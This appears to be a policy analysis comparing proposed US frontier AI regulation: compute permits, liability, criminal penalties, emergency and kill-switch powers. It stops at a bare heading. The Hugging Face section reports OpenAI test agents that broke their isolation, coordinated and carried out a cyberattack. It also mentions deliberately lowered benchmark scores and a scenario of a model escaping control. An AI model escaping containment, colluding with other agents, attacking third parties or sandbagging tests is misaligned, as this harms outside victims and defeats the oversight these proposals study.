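The 2024 bill provides for monitoring and reporting of high-performance AI chips, and thezvi asked which chips would count. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022 at about $1,600, has roughly a sixth of an H100's peak speed. American export rules for China have covered it since late 2023. A register that included it would list many people who use it only for gaming.

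According to *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, a registration policy would probably need registration by the manufacturer, a record of every transfer, and security features in the chip. Under *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a non-profit tracking body, the manufacturer would automatically send details of each new chip to the register, which would update the entry whenever someone sold the chip. The register would start with whatever identifiers chips already carry instead of waiting for better ones.

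Such a register records who owns a chip, but not who is renting it or what it is computing. To identify renters, officials also need cloud companies' customer records. The Center for AI Policy's model bill, the *Responsible AI Act (RAIA)* (2025), keeps hardware monitoring, and its identity checks at AI data centres would help to fill this gap. The Center presents the checks, along with the rules on physical security and cybersecurity, as a way to prevent unauthorised access, but investigators could also use them to learn whom to visit. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed similar checks, but only for foreign customers of American cloud companies.

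A rental record also puts an upper limit on training compute:

maximum compute = number of chips × peak speed × rental time

The true figure is lower, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

Future chips could supply better evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that report their location and others that cannot connect to more than a permitted number of other chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorts 20 such mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce, and finds that engineers have hardly examined the ones that policy proposals rely on. An agency that opened soon would therefore depend mainly on sales records and invoices.

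### Investigators and whistleblowers

Officials need legal powers to investigate suspicions that records raise. thezvi skipped the 2024 bill's remaining enforcement rules because they seemed standard. For a US regulator, the standard powers are to demand documents, compel testimony and inspect premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get one without evidence of a particular offence by showing that they chose the site under a neutral inspection plan. The Court has waived the warrant requirement for a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining.

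Frontier AI might eventually join that list. Until then, the agency could make consent to inspection a condition of each permit, alongside the outside audits and penetration tests that the 2024 bill already allows. Officials would still need a warrant to enter the offices of a company that never applied for a permit, and the evidence to support the warrant might have to come from someone who works there.

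The 2024 bill protects whistleblowers who report concerns or violations, and Gladstone AI asked Congress in June 2024 to explore similar protections. That month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower law covers illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were still legal. A licensing statute would partly solve this by making it illegal to exceed a permit. Congress could also offer informants a share of penalties. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases, and a similar reward may persuade an engineer who would otherwise keep quiet to protect valuable company shares.

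### Civil liability

According to thezvi's summary, the 2024 bill would impose both a duty of care and strict liability on AI developers. Ordinary negligence law requires a victim to show that the company was careless, but strict liability does not. Victims and the government could both sue, and courts could award punitive damages on top of compensation. Liability would be "joint and several", so a victim with $100 million in losses could collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible companies, which could then seek the others' shares from them.

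A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model was open-source or that nobody could have foreseen its misalignment. The bill does make an exception for "bona fide error". In American debt-collection law, a company claiming this defense must show that it made the mistake unintentionally and despite procedures designed to avoid it. If courts read the AI bill the same way, they would often end up asking whether the developer had been careful, which strict liability is supposed to make unnecessary. thezvi supports liability in principle but suspects the bill goes too far.

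CAIP's public description of the 2025 bill is milder. It promises a standard of care and "clear liability frameworks" for damage caused by AI.

Gladstone's full report proposes a duty of care that would require developers to prevent inadvertent harm, keep their systems from breaking into other people's, protect their weights and algorithms, and guard against unauthorised use. Strict liability would also apply unless the developer chose to enter Tier 3 and accept its licensing and security requirements. The report also calls for Congress to settle who is culpable at every level of the AI supply chain, which could extend to cloud companies and chip makers.

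The voluntary tier lets a developer act on its own estimate of the danger. Suppose Tier 3 would cost a small company $5 million, and its model might cause $1 billion in damage. If the company could pay for all the damage, entering the tier would make financial sense whenever it put the chance of the accident above 0.5 percent. But if it owns only $20 million, it cannot lose more than that, so entering makes financial sense only above 25 percent. Unless the law also requires insurance, the companies least able to pay for the damage therefore have the weakest incentive to enter.

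Strict liability still appears in proposals published after both organisations' original drafts. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with large-scale technological risks, published a model bill for state legislatures that would let victims bring class actions up to six years after they discover an injury. The bill would also void contracts that shift the cost from a frontier developer to its customers. Like CAIP's 2024 draft, it rules out the defence that a model behaved unexpectedly.

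### Crimes and sentences

The 2024 bill reserves its heaviest sentences, 10 to 25 years in prison, for people who knowingly defy the agency. thezvi lists five felonies:

- ignoring an emergency order without taking the steps in one's power to comply
- training a model after the agency has refused a permit
- knowingly violating the conditions of a permit
- knowingly making false statements in an application
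- fraudulently promising safety precautions

Misdemeanours carry six months to a year in jail, plus fines. These offences include using or improving a frontier model without a permit, recklessly failing to meet a requirement, submitting a knowingly incomplete or misleading application, and deliberately lowering a benchmark score to escape scrutiny.

The first misdemeanour creates a bad incentive, as thezvi points out. A developer that expects a refusal risks a year in prison if it trains without applying, but at least ten if it applies, is refused and trains anyway. He also thinks sabotaging a benchmark should be a felony, since it is equivalent to lying on an application. This seems right, because the monthly tests determine whether a medium-concern model needs permits. He otherwise defends the long sentences, arguing that prosecutors would have to prove knowledge or open defiance, so few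 people would go to prison for accidental violations.

Gladstone's proposed felonies likewise include defying an order to stop and breaching the conditions of a licence. The second could cover both a late report and a stolen model, so Congress would need to specify which conditions are serious enough for a breach to be a felony.

### A developer that trains past its limit

The company in the permit example rents 20,000 H100s to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, which the panel has made the limit in its training permit. The company reaches the limit after 145 days, but the model is still improving, so managers let the run continue for another 72 days. Training uses 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, and the extra rental costs about $69 million.

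| Design | What could reveal the overrun | Who investigates | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model bill | The cloud company's rental records, an employee, or the later deployment application | The new agency, with the Justice Department prosecuting | 10 to 25 years for anyone who knowingly broke the condition; up to a year for recklessness |
| 2025 model bill | The audit before deployment, if the developer is large enough | A private auditor, then the Frontier AI Administration | Extra safeguards or no deployment permit |
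| Gladstone's example regime | Monitoring under the licence, or an employee | FAISA | A felony for breaching the licence |

Under the 2024 bill, the chip register alone would not reveal an overrun, because the chips would not have moved or changed owner. The agency would also have to require cloud companies to report how long each customer used the chips. Even then, it could miss a small overrun. A 145-day rental could produce 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation or 1.2 × 10²⁶ at 48 percent, and only the developer's own training logs would show which. An extra 72 days of rental would be much easier to spot.

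The 2025 bill would not cover this company if it spends less than $1 billion on training. A larger developer could make the same decision without violating a permit, because it doesn't need one until deployment. The bill's team of government experts would track trends in AI, which is useful background, but they may not identify one customer's overrun.

Gladstone's example regime would have banned the original run. In the equivalent case, a Tier 3 developer has permission for 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 2,000 H100s. It reaches its limit after 116 days and the forbidden Tier 4 after 145, so officials have 29 days to notice the overrun. Monthly usage reports might arrive in time, but quarterly ones probably would not. If this happened before Congress had created FAISA, the overrun would have to be caught by the interagency task force that Harris and colleagues want to oversee the interim rules.

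### Chips held abroad

A US developer might train its models on chips rented in Malaysia or the Gulf. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so a licensing law would have to cover American developers' foreign training runs explicitly. Investigators would still need the foreign data centre's records. If the developer is also foreign, the agency could refuse to let it deploy the model in the United States, but that power would not stop someone who uses a model in an attack without seeking permission.

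Harris and colleagues would control chip exports first and seek international agreement afterwards. The order makes sense because nobody can recall a chip after it has left the country. But export controls don't stop all smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024.

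Chips that report their location would help. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This could reveal that a chip registered in Singapore had been moved to Beijing, but not what it was doing in either place. A chip that stopped replying might have been smuggled or just switched off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says honest owners could benefit by proving that their chips had not gone to a banned buyer.

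The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action* would require secure hardware for training advanced systems and licences for exporting high-end chips to restricted countries. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the Commerce Department keep track of chip sales and that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor computing abroad. In the second recommendation, IFP assumes that some governments will not cooperate.

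### Training spread across several sites

Jules Robins, a reader quoted by thezvi, thought the 2024 bill did not address training that does not need many specialised chips in one place. He pointed to recent work at Google and compared the method to SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to search for alien radio signals. thezvi replied that distributed training would be very inefficient for some time, and hard to scale up to dangerous models.

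He was probably right about home computers. Matching the company's 20,000 H100s would take 120,000 RTX 4090s, even if slow internet connections didn't slow the training. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens using machines on three continents. This took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a seventeenth of the bill's lowest compute threshold.

A developer can spread a run over a few large data centres, as Google had already done with its Gemini Ultra model by the end of 2023. The 2024 bill's training rules would still apply, because they count the compute used for the whole run wherever the chips are, but the run would be harder to detect. Ten cloud companies that each rent out 2,000 chips may have no reason to suspect a run of 20,000, particularly if the customer uses ten subsidiaries. The agency would have to combine the reports itself,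 and the identity checks would have to establish who controls each customer.

### Whether fines would deter a large lab

The general federal statute on fines lets a court fine a company up to $500,000 for a felony, or twice what the company gained or its victims lost, unless the offence carries a higher maximum. In the example, $500,000 pays for about twelve hours on the rented cluster. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act takes in $500,000 in about nine hours. The leading labs of 2026 have annual revenues of tens of billions of dollars, and a lab with $50 billion takes in $500,000 in about five minutes.

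The chance of being caught makes this worse. A company that cares only about money will break a rule unless

penalty > gain from the violation ÷ probability of detection

If an illegal training run is worth $1 billion to a lab and the agency detects one in four, the penalty must exceed $4 billion to deter it. A fine of twice the gain would be too small, and prosecutors would first have to prove the gain to a jury. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, but for a lab with $50 billion in revenue that is $1.5 billion, also too little.

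CAIP's 2024 bill addresses this with prison terms, which executives would have to serve themselves, unlike fines, which shareholders can end up paying. Guilt would be hard to prove in a large lab, because the executive who knows the permit's terms may not know that an engineer has extended a run, and the engineer may not know the terms. Congress could require a named officer to certify the compute total, as chief executives have had to certify company accounts since 2002. Permits also give the agency leverage that an ordinary prosecutor lacks, because a lab that needs approval for its next model may fear a delay of several months more than any fine.

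### Controls on publishing research

A compute limit weakens whenever someone publishes a way to train the same model with less compute. Gladstone's full report discusses controls on publishing AI capabilities research and raises the concern that such research often happens outside the major labs. Besides FlashAttention, its examples include DPO and AutoGPT. DPO (direct preference optimisation), a training method that Stanford researchers published in 2023, adjusts a model using pairs of answers, one better than the other. Developers use it to make models more helpful and to make them refuse dangerous requests. AutoGPT, a free program from an independent developer, lets a language model work through a series of steps towards a goal.

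University researchers and hobbyists would need clearance. A ban on DPO would have held back safety work as well as other research, and would have done little to restrain foreign laboratories. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, has published several of its own methods for saving compute.

Biology offers a small precedent for government review of research before publication. In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The board dropped its objection the following March after reviewing revised versions, and the journals published both papers. The board had only two papers to judge, and specialists already understood the danger. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025. Officials could screen that many with enough staff, but they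 would often have to guess what a result might lead to. For example, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages.

Since 1985 federal policy has been to leave fundamental research unrestricted unless the government classifies it. Requiring a licence to publish a scientific paper would also be a clearer case of prior restraint than requiring a permit to train a model. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* takes the opposite position from Gladstone and urges frontier companies to share more about the automation of AI research, partly so that outsiders can do better safety work. The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because a company can disclose that a new method halved its training compute without publishing the method. That disclosure gives a regulator what it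 needs to revise a threshold.

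## Emergency powers

Under the 2024 model bill, officials would have 60 days to decide on a permit, which is far too slow if a model is already doing damage. The Administrative Procedure Act already lets federal agencies suspend a licence without the usual warning and chance to comply when public safety requires it. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can ground an airline at once. The airline can challenge the immediate grounding before the National Transportation Safety Board, which has five days to rule.

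An AI agency that issued permits could therefore probably suspend one quickly without special powers. The emergency clauses in the CAIP and Gladstone proposals would go further by letting the government stop companies that have broken no rule.

### The 2024 model bill

Section 16 of the bill, in thezvi's summary, lets the president declare an emergency because of a national security risk related to AI. The emergency can last up to a year, and only Congress can extend it. In the meantime the government may:

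- suspend permits
- stop activities related to frontier AI
- require safety precautions
- seize model weights
- limit access to hardware
- impose a general moratorium
- take other actions, consistent with the rest of the statute, that the agency head thinks necessary against "an imminent major security risk"

The word "imminent" appears only in the last item. If imminence is required only there, a president could declare an emergency over a danger that experts expect in two years and use the first six powers immediately.

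According to Neil Chilson's article in Reason, once the president had declared an emergency, the agency head could enforce these orders by seizing and destroying hardware and software. Guards could take "full possession and control" of buildings or equipment and remove people from them. The agency could also call on the FBI and the US Marshals. Destruction deserves more caution than the other powers, because a court can lift a suspension or return a seized computer but can't restore what officials have destroyed. The bill would be safer if it required a judge's approval before officials destroyed anything.

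Chilson and CAIP disagree about what the agency head could do without the president. Chilson writes that the head alone could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months. Green-Lowe replied that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. The two accounts are compatible if an order can run for six months but needs the president's approval after two. Even on Green-Lowe's account, a single appointee could close the industry for two months. A shutdown of that length would cost the company in the permit example about $58 million in idle chips alone. If the order also switched off models already in use, a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue could lose about $8 billion in sales.

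The agency could also bring in new rules faster than usual. A major federal rule normally waits 60 days before it takes effect, so that Congress can review it. The 2024 bill would let the agency head skip the wait by telling Congress in writing that delay would increase a major security risk. Congress could still reject the rule by resolution, and an agency normally may not reissue a rejected rule in substantially the same form. But the bill would treat a rule as new if it changed one threshold or consequence by at least 20 percent. If Congress rejected a moratorium on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, the agency could issue a stricter one at 8 × 10²⁵. thezvi supports skipping the wait but would delete the 20 percent clause.

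One clause in the draft preserves the emergency powers "granted by Section 11", but in thezvi's summary Section 11 deals with appeals, probably because the drafters renumbered the bill and missed a reference. A court would most likely read the clause as intended, though a company fighting an emergency order would raise the error.

### Who pays for a mistaken order

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) kept emergency powers in its 2025 model bill, which it says sets out specific procedures for government intervention and provides for compensating innocent parties. The obvious candidates for compensation are organisations harmed by an order aimed at someone else, such as a hospital that relies on a suspended model or a data centre whose customer caused the emergency. A careful developer caught by an industry-wide moratorium might also count as innocent, but compensating such developers would cost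 far more.

The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, but cases from the Second World War leave large gaps. In 1951 the Supreme Court upheld compensation for a coal mine the government had seized and run during a labour dispute. The next year it refused compensation to oil companies whose depots in Manila the army had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese. In 1958 it refused to compensate gold mines the government had ordered to close so that their workers would go to more essential mines. By analogy, an AI company could probably claim compensation if officials took over its data centre, but probably not for a moratorium. A promise of compensation in the statute would therefore matter most to companies the government had ordered to stop work.

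Gladstone's full report proposes that the government could suspend licences during an emergency, order companies to take precautions or halt particular activities, and even impose a general moratorium. A company could later sue for its economic losses if the action turned out to be unjustified.

Who pays for a pause depends on what "unjustified" means. Suppose officials have good evidence that a training run has a 5 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected loss is $500 million, so a two-month pause that costs $58 million is sensible. Yet in 19 out of 20 such cases, nothing would have gone wrong. If courts judge a pause by whether the damage would have happened, the government will usually have to pay for sensible decisions. If they judge it by the evidence available at the time, the government owes nothing when that evidence was good, but a harmless company bears the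 cost of the pause. Congress could avoid this by compensating harmless companies whether or not the evidence was good. Taxpayers would bear the cost, so the prospect of a lawsuit would reassure companies more than it restrained officials.

### What existing law allows

thezvi argues that the president already has the practical ability to shut down a dangerous AI project, although he admits to some confusion about which emergency powers exist. The Supreme Court has been less generous. In 1952, during the Korean War, it ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because no statute authorised it. A president who wanted to close a lab would need to find a statute that did.

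*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), reviews the laws the government could already use. Among the most promising are the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the Defense Production Act and the export control rules. Each was written for another purpose, and a president would have to stretch it to stop an American company's model. The memorandum concludes that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation.

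The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block transactions involving a foreign interest after declaring a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from outside the United States. It suits a case in which a foreign government has stolen a model's weights, but it fits poorly when an American model goes wrong on American servers. The statute also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked an attempt to ban TikTok. A lab could argue that the exemption also covers a model's answers.

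An IEEPA emergency lasts a year, but the president can renew it alone. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since Jimmy Carter declared it in 1979. Congress can vote to end an emergency, though it needs two-thirds of both houses if the president vetoes the resolution. The 2024 model bill is stricter because an emergency would end after a year unless Congress voted to continue it.

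The Defense Production Act of 1950 is meant to get things made. According to a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, it lets the president take "appropriate actions" so that critical components and technology are available for defence, in peacetime as well as in an emergency. A stop order has nearly the opposite purpose. The government might still be able to halt a training run by using the Act to put its own orders first. If it claimed most of a cluster for defence work, the lab's training run there would have to stop, though the government would have to pay for the computing. The Mercatus paper argues that President Biden's 2023 executive order already exceeded the Act in parts, having relied on it to demand reports about large training runs. A judge who accepted that argument would be very unlikely to let a president use the Act to close a lab.

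Under a 2018 statute, the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends sensitive technology abroad, even when there is no emergency. Giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The department can impose the requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in April 2025 for Nvidia's H20 chips. Nvidia expected to lose about $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments for the Chinese market, and the statute did not require the government to compensate it. Congress also exempted these decisions from the usual public comment period and from most ordinary court review.

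| Law | Trigger | Could it stop a training run in the US? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model bill | A national security risk related to AI | Yes | After a year, unless Congress extends it |
| IEEPA | An unusual threat, largely from abroad | Only where there is a foreign interest | The president stops renewing it, or Congress overrides a veto |
| Defense Production Act | A defence need | Indirectly, by claiming the chips | The government withdraws its order |
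| Export controls | National security or foreign policy | Not directly, but they can limit who works on or uses the model | The Commerce Department lifts them |

### How export controls removed two models from public access

Anthropic published safety documentation for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. It wrote that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. That month, the administration used export controls to force the Fable and Mythos models out of public access, the Center for American Progress reported.

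A rule that restricts foreigners' access to a model can also shut out Americans, because a company can't easily tell which users of a public chatbot are foreign. To comply with a strict export rule, the company would have to check every user's citizenship, including that of foreign students and engineers living in the United States. It might also have to keep its own foreign employees away from the model. Withdrawing the model from everyone is quicker and safer for the company.

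This use of the law is open to challenge because the Commerce Department had long treated customers who run software on someone else's server differently from customers who receive a copy, and Claude's users never receive its weights. But a company that sued would have to overcome the statute's limits on court review, would lose sales while it waited, and would be suing the department that decides on its future licences.

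The Fable line was back in public use by 1 September, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, according to 9to5Mac. The export statute sets no deadline for lifting a restriction like the one on Anthropic.

According to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, the June 2026 executive order on voluntary testing asked agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that in early August the administration finalised a voluntary framework for the most capable models but declined to publish it. Secrecy about the tests makes some sense, since a published list of dangerous abilities could help an attacker. But without seeing any of the framework, Congress and rival companies can't easily tell whether officials are treating everyone alike.

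In June, the administration removed two leading models from the market without declaring an emergency under an AI statute, because no such statute existed. This weakens the argument that Congress can avoid emergency powers over AI by declining to create them. Under the 2024 bill, the president would at least have had to declare a time-limited emergency to remove the models.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test

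Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, suffered a cyberattack on 11–13 July 2026 and disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that a large group of its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their cyber skills, and moved to contain them. This chronology comes from OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack.

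A regulator could have learned of the attack from the victim on 16 July, three days after it ended, but it would probably not have known whose agents were responsible until 20 July. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents, even though it could observe them far more closely than any agency could. Live monitoring of the test might have shortened that delay, but a duty to report incidents would not have, because a company has to notice an incident before it can report it.

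The breach also helped draw attention to a narrower proposal. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The department would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill's text, posted as the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is timestamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything, although the date of introduction suggests a reaction to the breach.

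Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes a bill that would cover companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model whose training compute cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to be able to cut off users and shut the model down completely, and they would have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

| Design | When officials would probably have known of OpenAI's role | What they could have ordered |
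|---|---|---|
| 2024 model bill | About 20 July, through the incident reporting plan in OpenAI's permit application | Suspension of permits at once; the full list of emergency powers after a declaration |
| 2025 model bill | About 20 July, or earlier if the government's monitoring team noticed something | A delay to the deployment permit, or intervention under the emergency procedures |
| Gladstone's regime | About 20 July, if the licence required incident reports | Suspension of the licence, extra precautions or a moratorium |
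| AI Kill Switch Act | By 4 August, if the 15 days ran from 20 July | Throttling, suspension or shutdown, if the incident qualified |

The Gladstone row assumes that the agency had raised its thresholds. Under the example figures, OpenAI almost certainly could not have trained these models legally.

The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the OpenAI breach. Tom's Hardware describes the shutdown power as covering a deployed model that causes catastrophic harm, but OpenAI's agents were in an internal test. Incidents that a company must report include unintended conduct that kills ten or more people. The breach killed nobody, so it could have qualified only through the damage it caused. If Congress wants to cover such cases, the bill should include models in testing and count a serious break-in as an incident.

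By the time any of these agencies could have acted, the attack was over and OpenAI was containing its agents. An order on 20 July could still have required OpenAI to pause training until the agency decided it was safe to resume. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, but it chose that period itself. The agency could also have checked whether other labs were running similar tests with the same weaknesses.

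In this case, the government would have needed little more than the power to suspend a permit. A president could perhaps have called the breach a national security risk and declared an emergency under the 2024 bill, but a moratorium on the whole industry would have been hard to defend once the agents had stopped. The Kill Switch Act addresses this by requiring each order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. The duty to keep records is especially valuable because investigators need them to work out what happened, and the evidence could be lost in a hurried shutdown or in a seizure followed by destruction under the 2024 bill.

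The Kill Switch Act sets a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying an order. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day and would quickly comply. A lab with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could lose more by switching off its main model than by paying the fine. The lab's executives would find the prison terms in CAIP's 2024 bill much harder to ignore.

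In the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a private auditor would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the government for a possible emergency order.

### Speed against abuse

When the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) launched its first bill, it quoted Green-Lowe as saying that the government "must be prepared to intervene rapidly in an AI-related emergency". The Hugging Face attack lasted about three days, while a new federal rule commonly takes more than a year, which supports his point about speed. The attack also shows the limits of emergency powers, which are most useful against a danger that continues for weeks, such as a training run that keeps producing worse results in safety tests, or a model that a company is about to publish.

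Chilson calls the emergency powers in the 2024 bill "dictatorial" and objects that they are unchecked. thezvi supports the powers, though he accepts that a government allowed to break the law in an emergency will create emergencies to do so. He objects even more "when you do it anyway and call it something else". He thinks that a president must be able to order a dangerous project to stop, and that voters can remove a president who misuses the power.

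Elections are a weak check on an order that lasts two months, because a start-up could run out of money long before the next election. Companies also have reason to settle with officials instead of waiting. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences, even though the export control statute forbids fees for licence applications. An official who could suspend a lab's permits during an emergency would have at least as much bargaining power.

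In a lecture published by LawAI, the speaker expects AI to concentrate authority in the White House through five mechanisms, the first of which is an expansion of emergency powers in response to AI crises. If that is right, a president will claim broad powers after a serious incident whatever the statute provides, and the practical question is whether Congress has set any limits beforehand.

The 2024 bill's main limits are the one-year maximum and the need for presidential approval of a longer agency order. Other clauses weaken court oversight. A court could set aside a rule that tightened a definition or scoring criterion only if it found clear and convincing evidence that doing so would not pose major security risks, or that the agency head had exceeded the agency's authority. If a judge found part of the Act unconstitutional, the bill would ask the judge to amend that part to reduce security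 risks as far as the Constitution allowed. Matt Mittelsteadt, a critic whom thezvi quotes, took this to mean that AI is too scary for the Constitution, while thezvi thought it was good law. Theمclause would probably make little difference, because federal courts are reluctant to rewrite statutes.

Chilson also points out that prosecutors could charge agency employees who "willfully and intentionally" refuse to perform their duties under the Act. The drafters may have wanted to stop a hostile administration from leaving the law unenforced. But the clause might also frighten employees who believe an emergency order is improper, and they are often the first to object.

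The other designs rely on different checks. Gladstone would let companies sue for damages, which helps only those that stay in business long enough to do so. The Kill Switch Act requires consultation and proportionate orders, and provides for an audit after the company confirms it has complied. Export controls have the fewest checks, as Anthropic's case suggests.

An order to shut down a chatbot raises the same First Amendment problem as a permit requirement. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) classify restrictions on access to a model through its developer's servers as an administrative prior restraint. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt frontier AI development worldwide, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles. The government's case would be strongest if it could point to a specific danger and the order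 ended soon.

Other areas of law combine speed with review. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days. An AI statute could let the agency stop one company immediately for up to 14 days and give that company a hearing within five days, as airlines get. A longer order, or one that covered the whole industry, would need the president's signature and a judge's approval. This process would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face breach, and it would limit how long an official with a grudge could abuse the power.

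### Preparing for the decision

Emergency powers also depend on someone recognising the emergency. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI to do this. By law, its director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could place warnings in the President's Daily Brief, a summary of intelligence, and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. This would improve any of the designs, including the present use of export controls, because it would involve professional model testers before the president makes a decision.

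*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith, Katzke and Bullock, 2024) examines the government's readiness for three scenarios: a model escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, and AI makes biological weapons easier to obtain. The three cases call for different first steps. Officials might order a lab to disconnect an escaping model, but after a theft they would need intelligence agencies and diplomats more than a shutdown order, since the thief already has a copy.

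*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding early overregulation while building up the government's ability to respond later. Congress could fund expertise and planning now without deciding whether frontier AI needs permits. This approach is attractive if officials get enough warning to use that ability. It is less attractive if the first serious incident moves as fast as the July attack, because Congress would still have to pass a law authorizing officials to act.

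The Hugging Face case suggests that Gladstone's contingency plans should specify which records a lab must hand over on the first day, who in government can read them, and what those readers would have to find before a 14-day pause is extended. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and METR published its account more than five weeks after OpenAI had identified them. An official deciding on 20 July would have known only a small part of what happened.

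## Leadership, legal form, staff and budget

The 2024 model bill would leave most of the important decisions to the agency's Administrator, who would be nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The Administrator would appoint the AI Judges, revise the rubrics and thresholds, and send Congress a yearly report with statistics.

An agency that depends this heavily on one appointee can stall when the post is empty. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in July 2010 with a single director. Forty-four Republican senators then announced that they would not confirm anyone until Congress replaced the director with a commission, and the Senate did not confirm the first director until July 2013. A three-year delay would run past the 2024 bill's deadlines for defining "extremely high-concern" systems and writing their deployment requirements. An acting head could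 do some of this work, but would be less able to refuse a powerful company.

### Deputies and judges

The bill creates several specialised posts below the Administrator. They include an office, abbreviated in the draft as DAIS, that chooses the benchmarks for the monthly tests, and a Deputy Administrator for Public Interest. Jules Robins, the reader whom thezvi quotes, was pleased that a second person in the agency, apparently this deputy, would have legal standing to challenge the head for not being cautious enough. He regretted that confidentiality rules could hinder the deputy.

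This is an unusual check. Federal courts are reluctant to hear lawsuits between executive officials, and a deputy who embarrasses the Administrator may be fired. The check also applies only to decisions that are too lenient, since a company that thinks the agency is too strict has to bring its own appeal.

The AI Judges raise a constitutional problem. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Senate-confirmed official in the Patent Office must be able to review patent judges' decisions. Under the 2024 bill, as thezvi describes it, an appeal goes from the three judges to a permanent board and then to the courts. This arrangement would probably be unconstitutional for the same reason unless the Administrator can overrule the board or the Senate confirms its members. But an Administrator who can overrule the board can also intervene in a single company's permit, which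 the random panels were partly meant to prevent.

The judges also could not impose large fines without legal risk. The Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties. Refusing a permit is a different kind of decision, which agencies have long made without juries.

### How the agency would make and revise rules

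Gladstone and CAIP both want the agency to be able to change its rules quickly. In a comment under *On the Gladstone Report*, Edouard Harris defended giving the regulator "fairly broad rule-setting flexibility" on the same grounds that he printed only example thresholds. CAIP's bill lets the Administrator update technical definitions and issue certain rules faster.

Congress could still reject a rule by a simple majority in each house, without a filibuster in the Senate. But the president can veto the resolution, and has little reason to sign one that cancels a rule a member of the administration has just written. Congress had overturned only one rule this way before 2017, then overturned 16 in 2017 and 2018, most of them left over from the Obama administration. The procedure is therefore useful mainly to a new administration that wants to cancel its predecessor's last rules. An AI company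 that objected to a rule halfway through a president's term would have a better chance in court.

### What judges would let the agency decide

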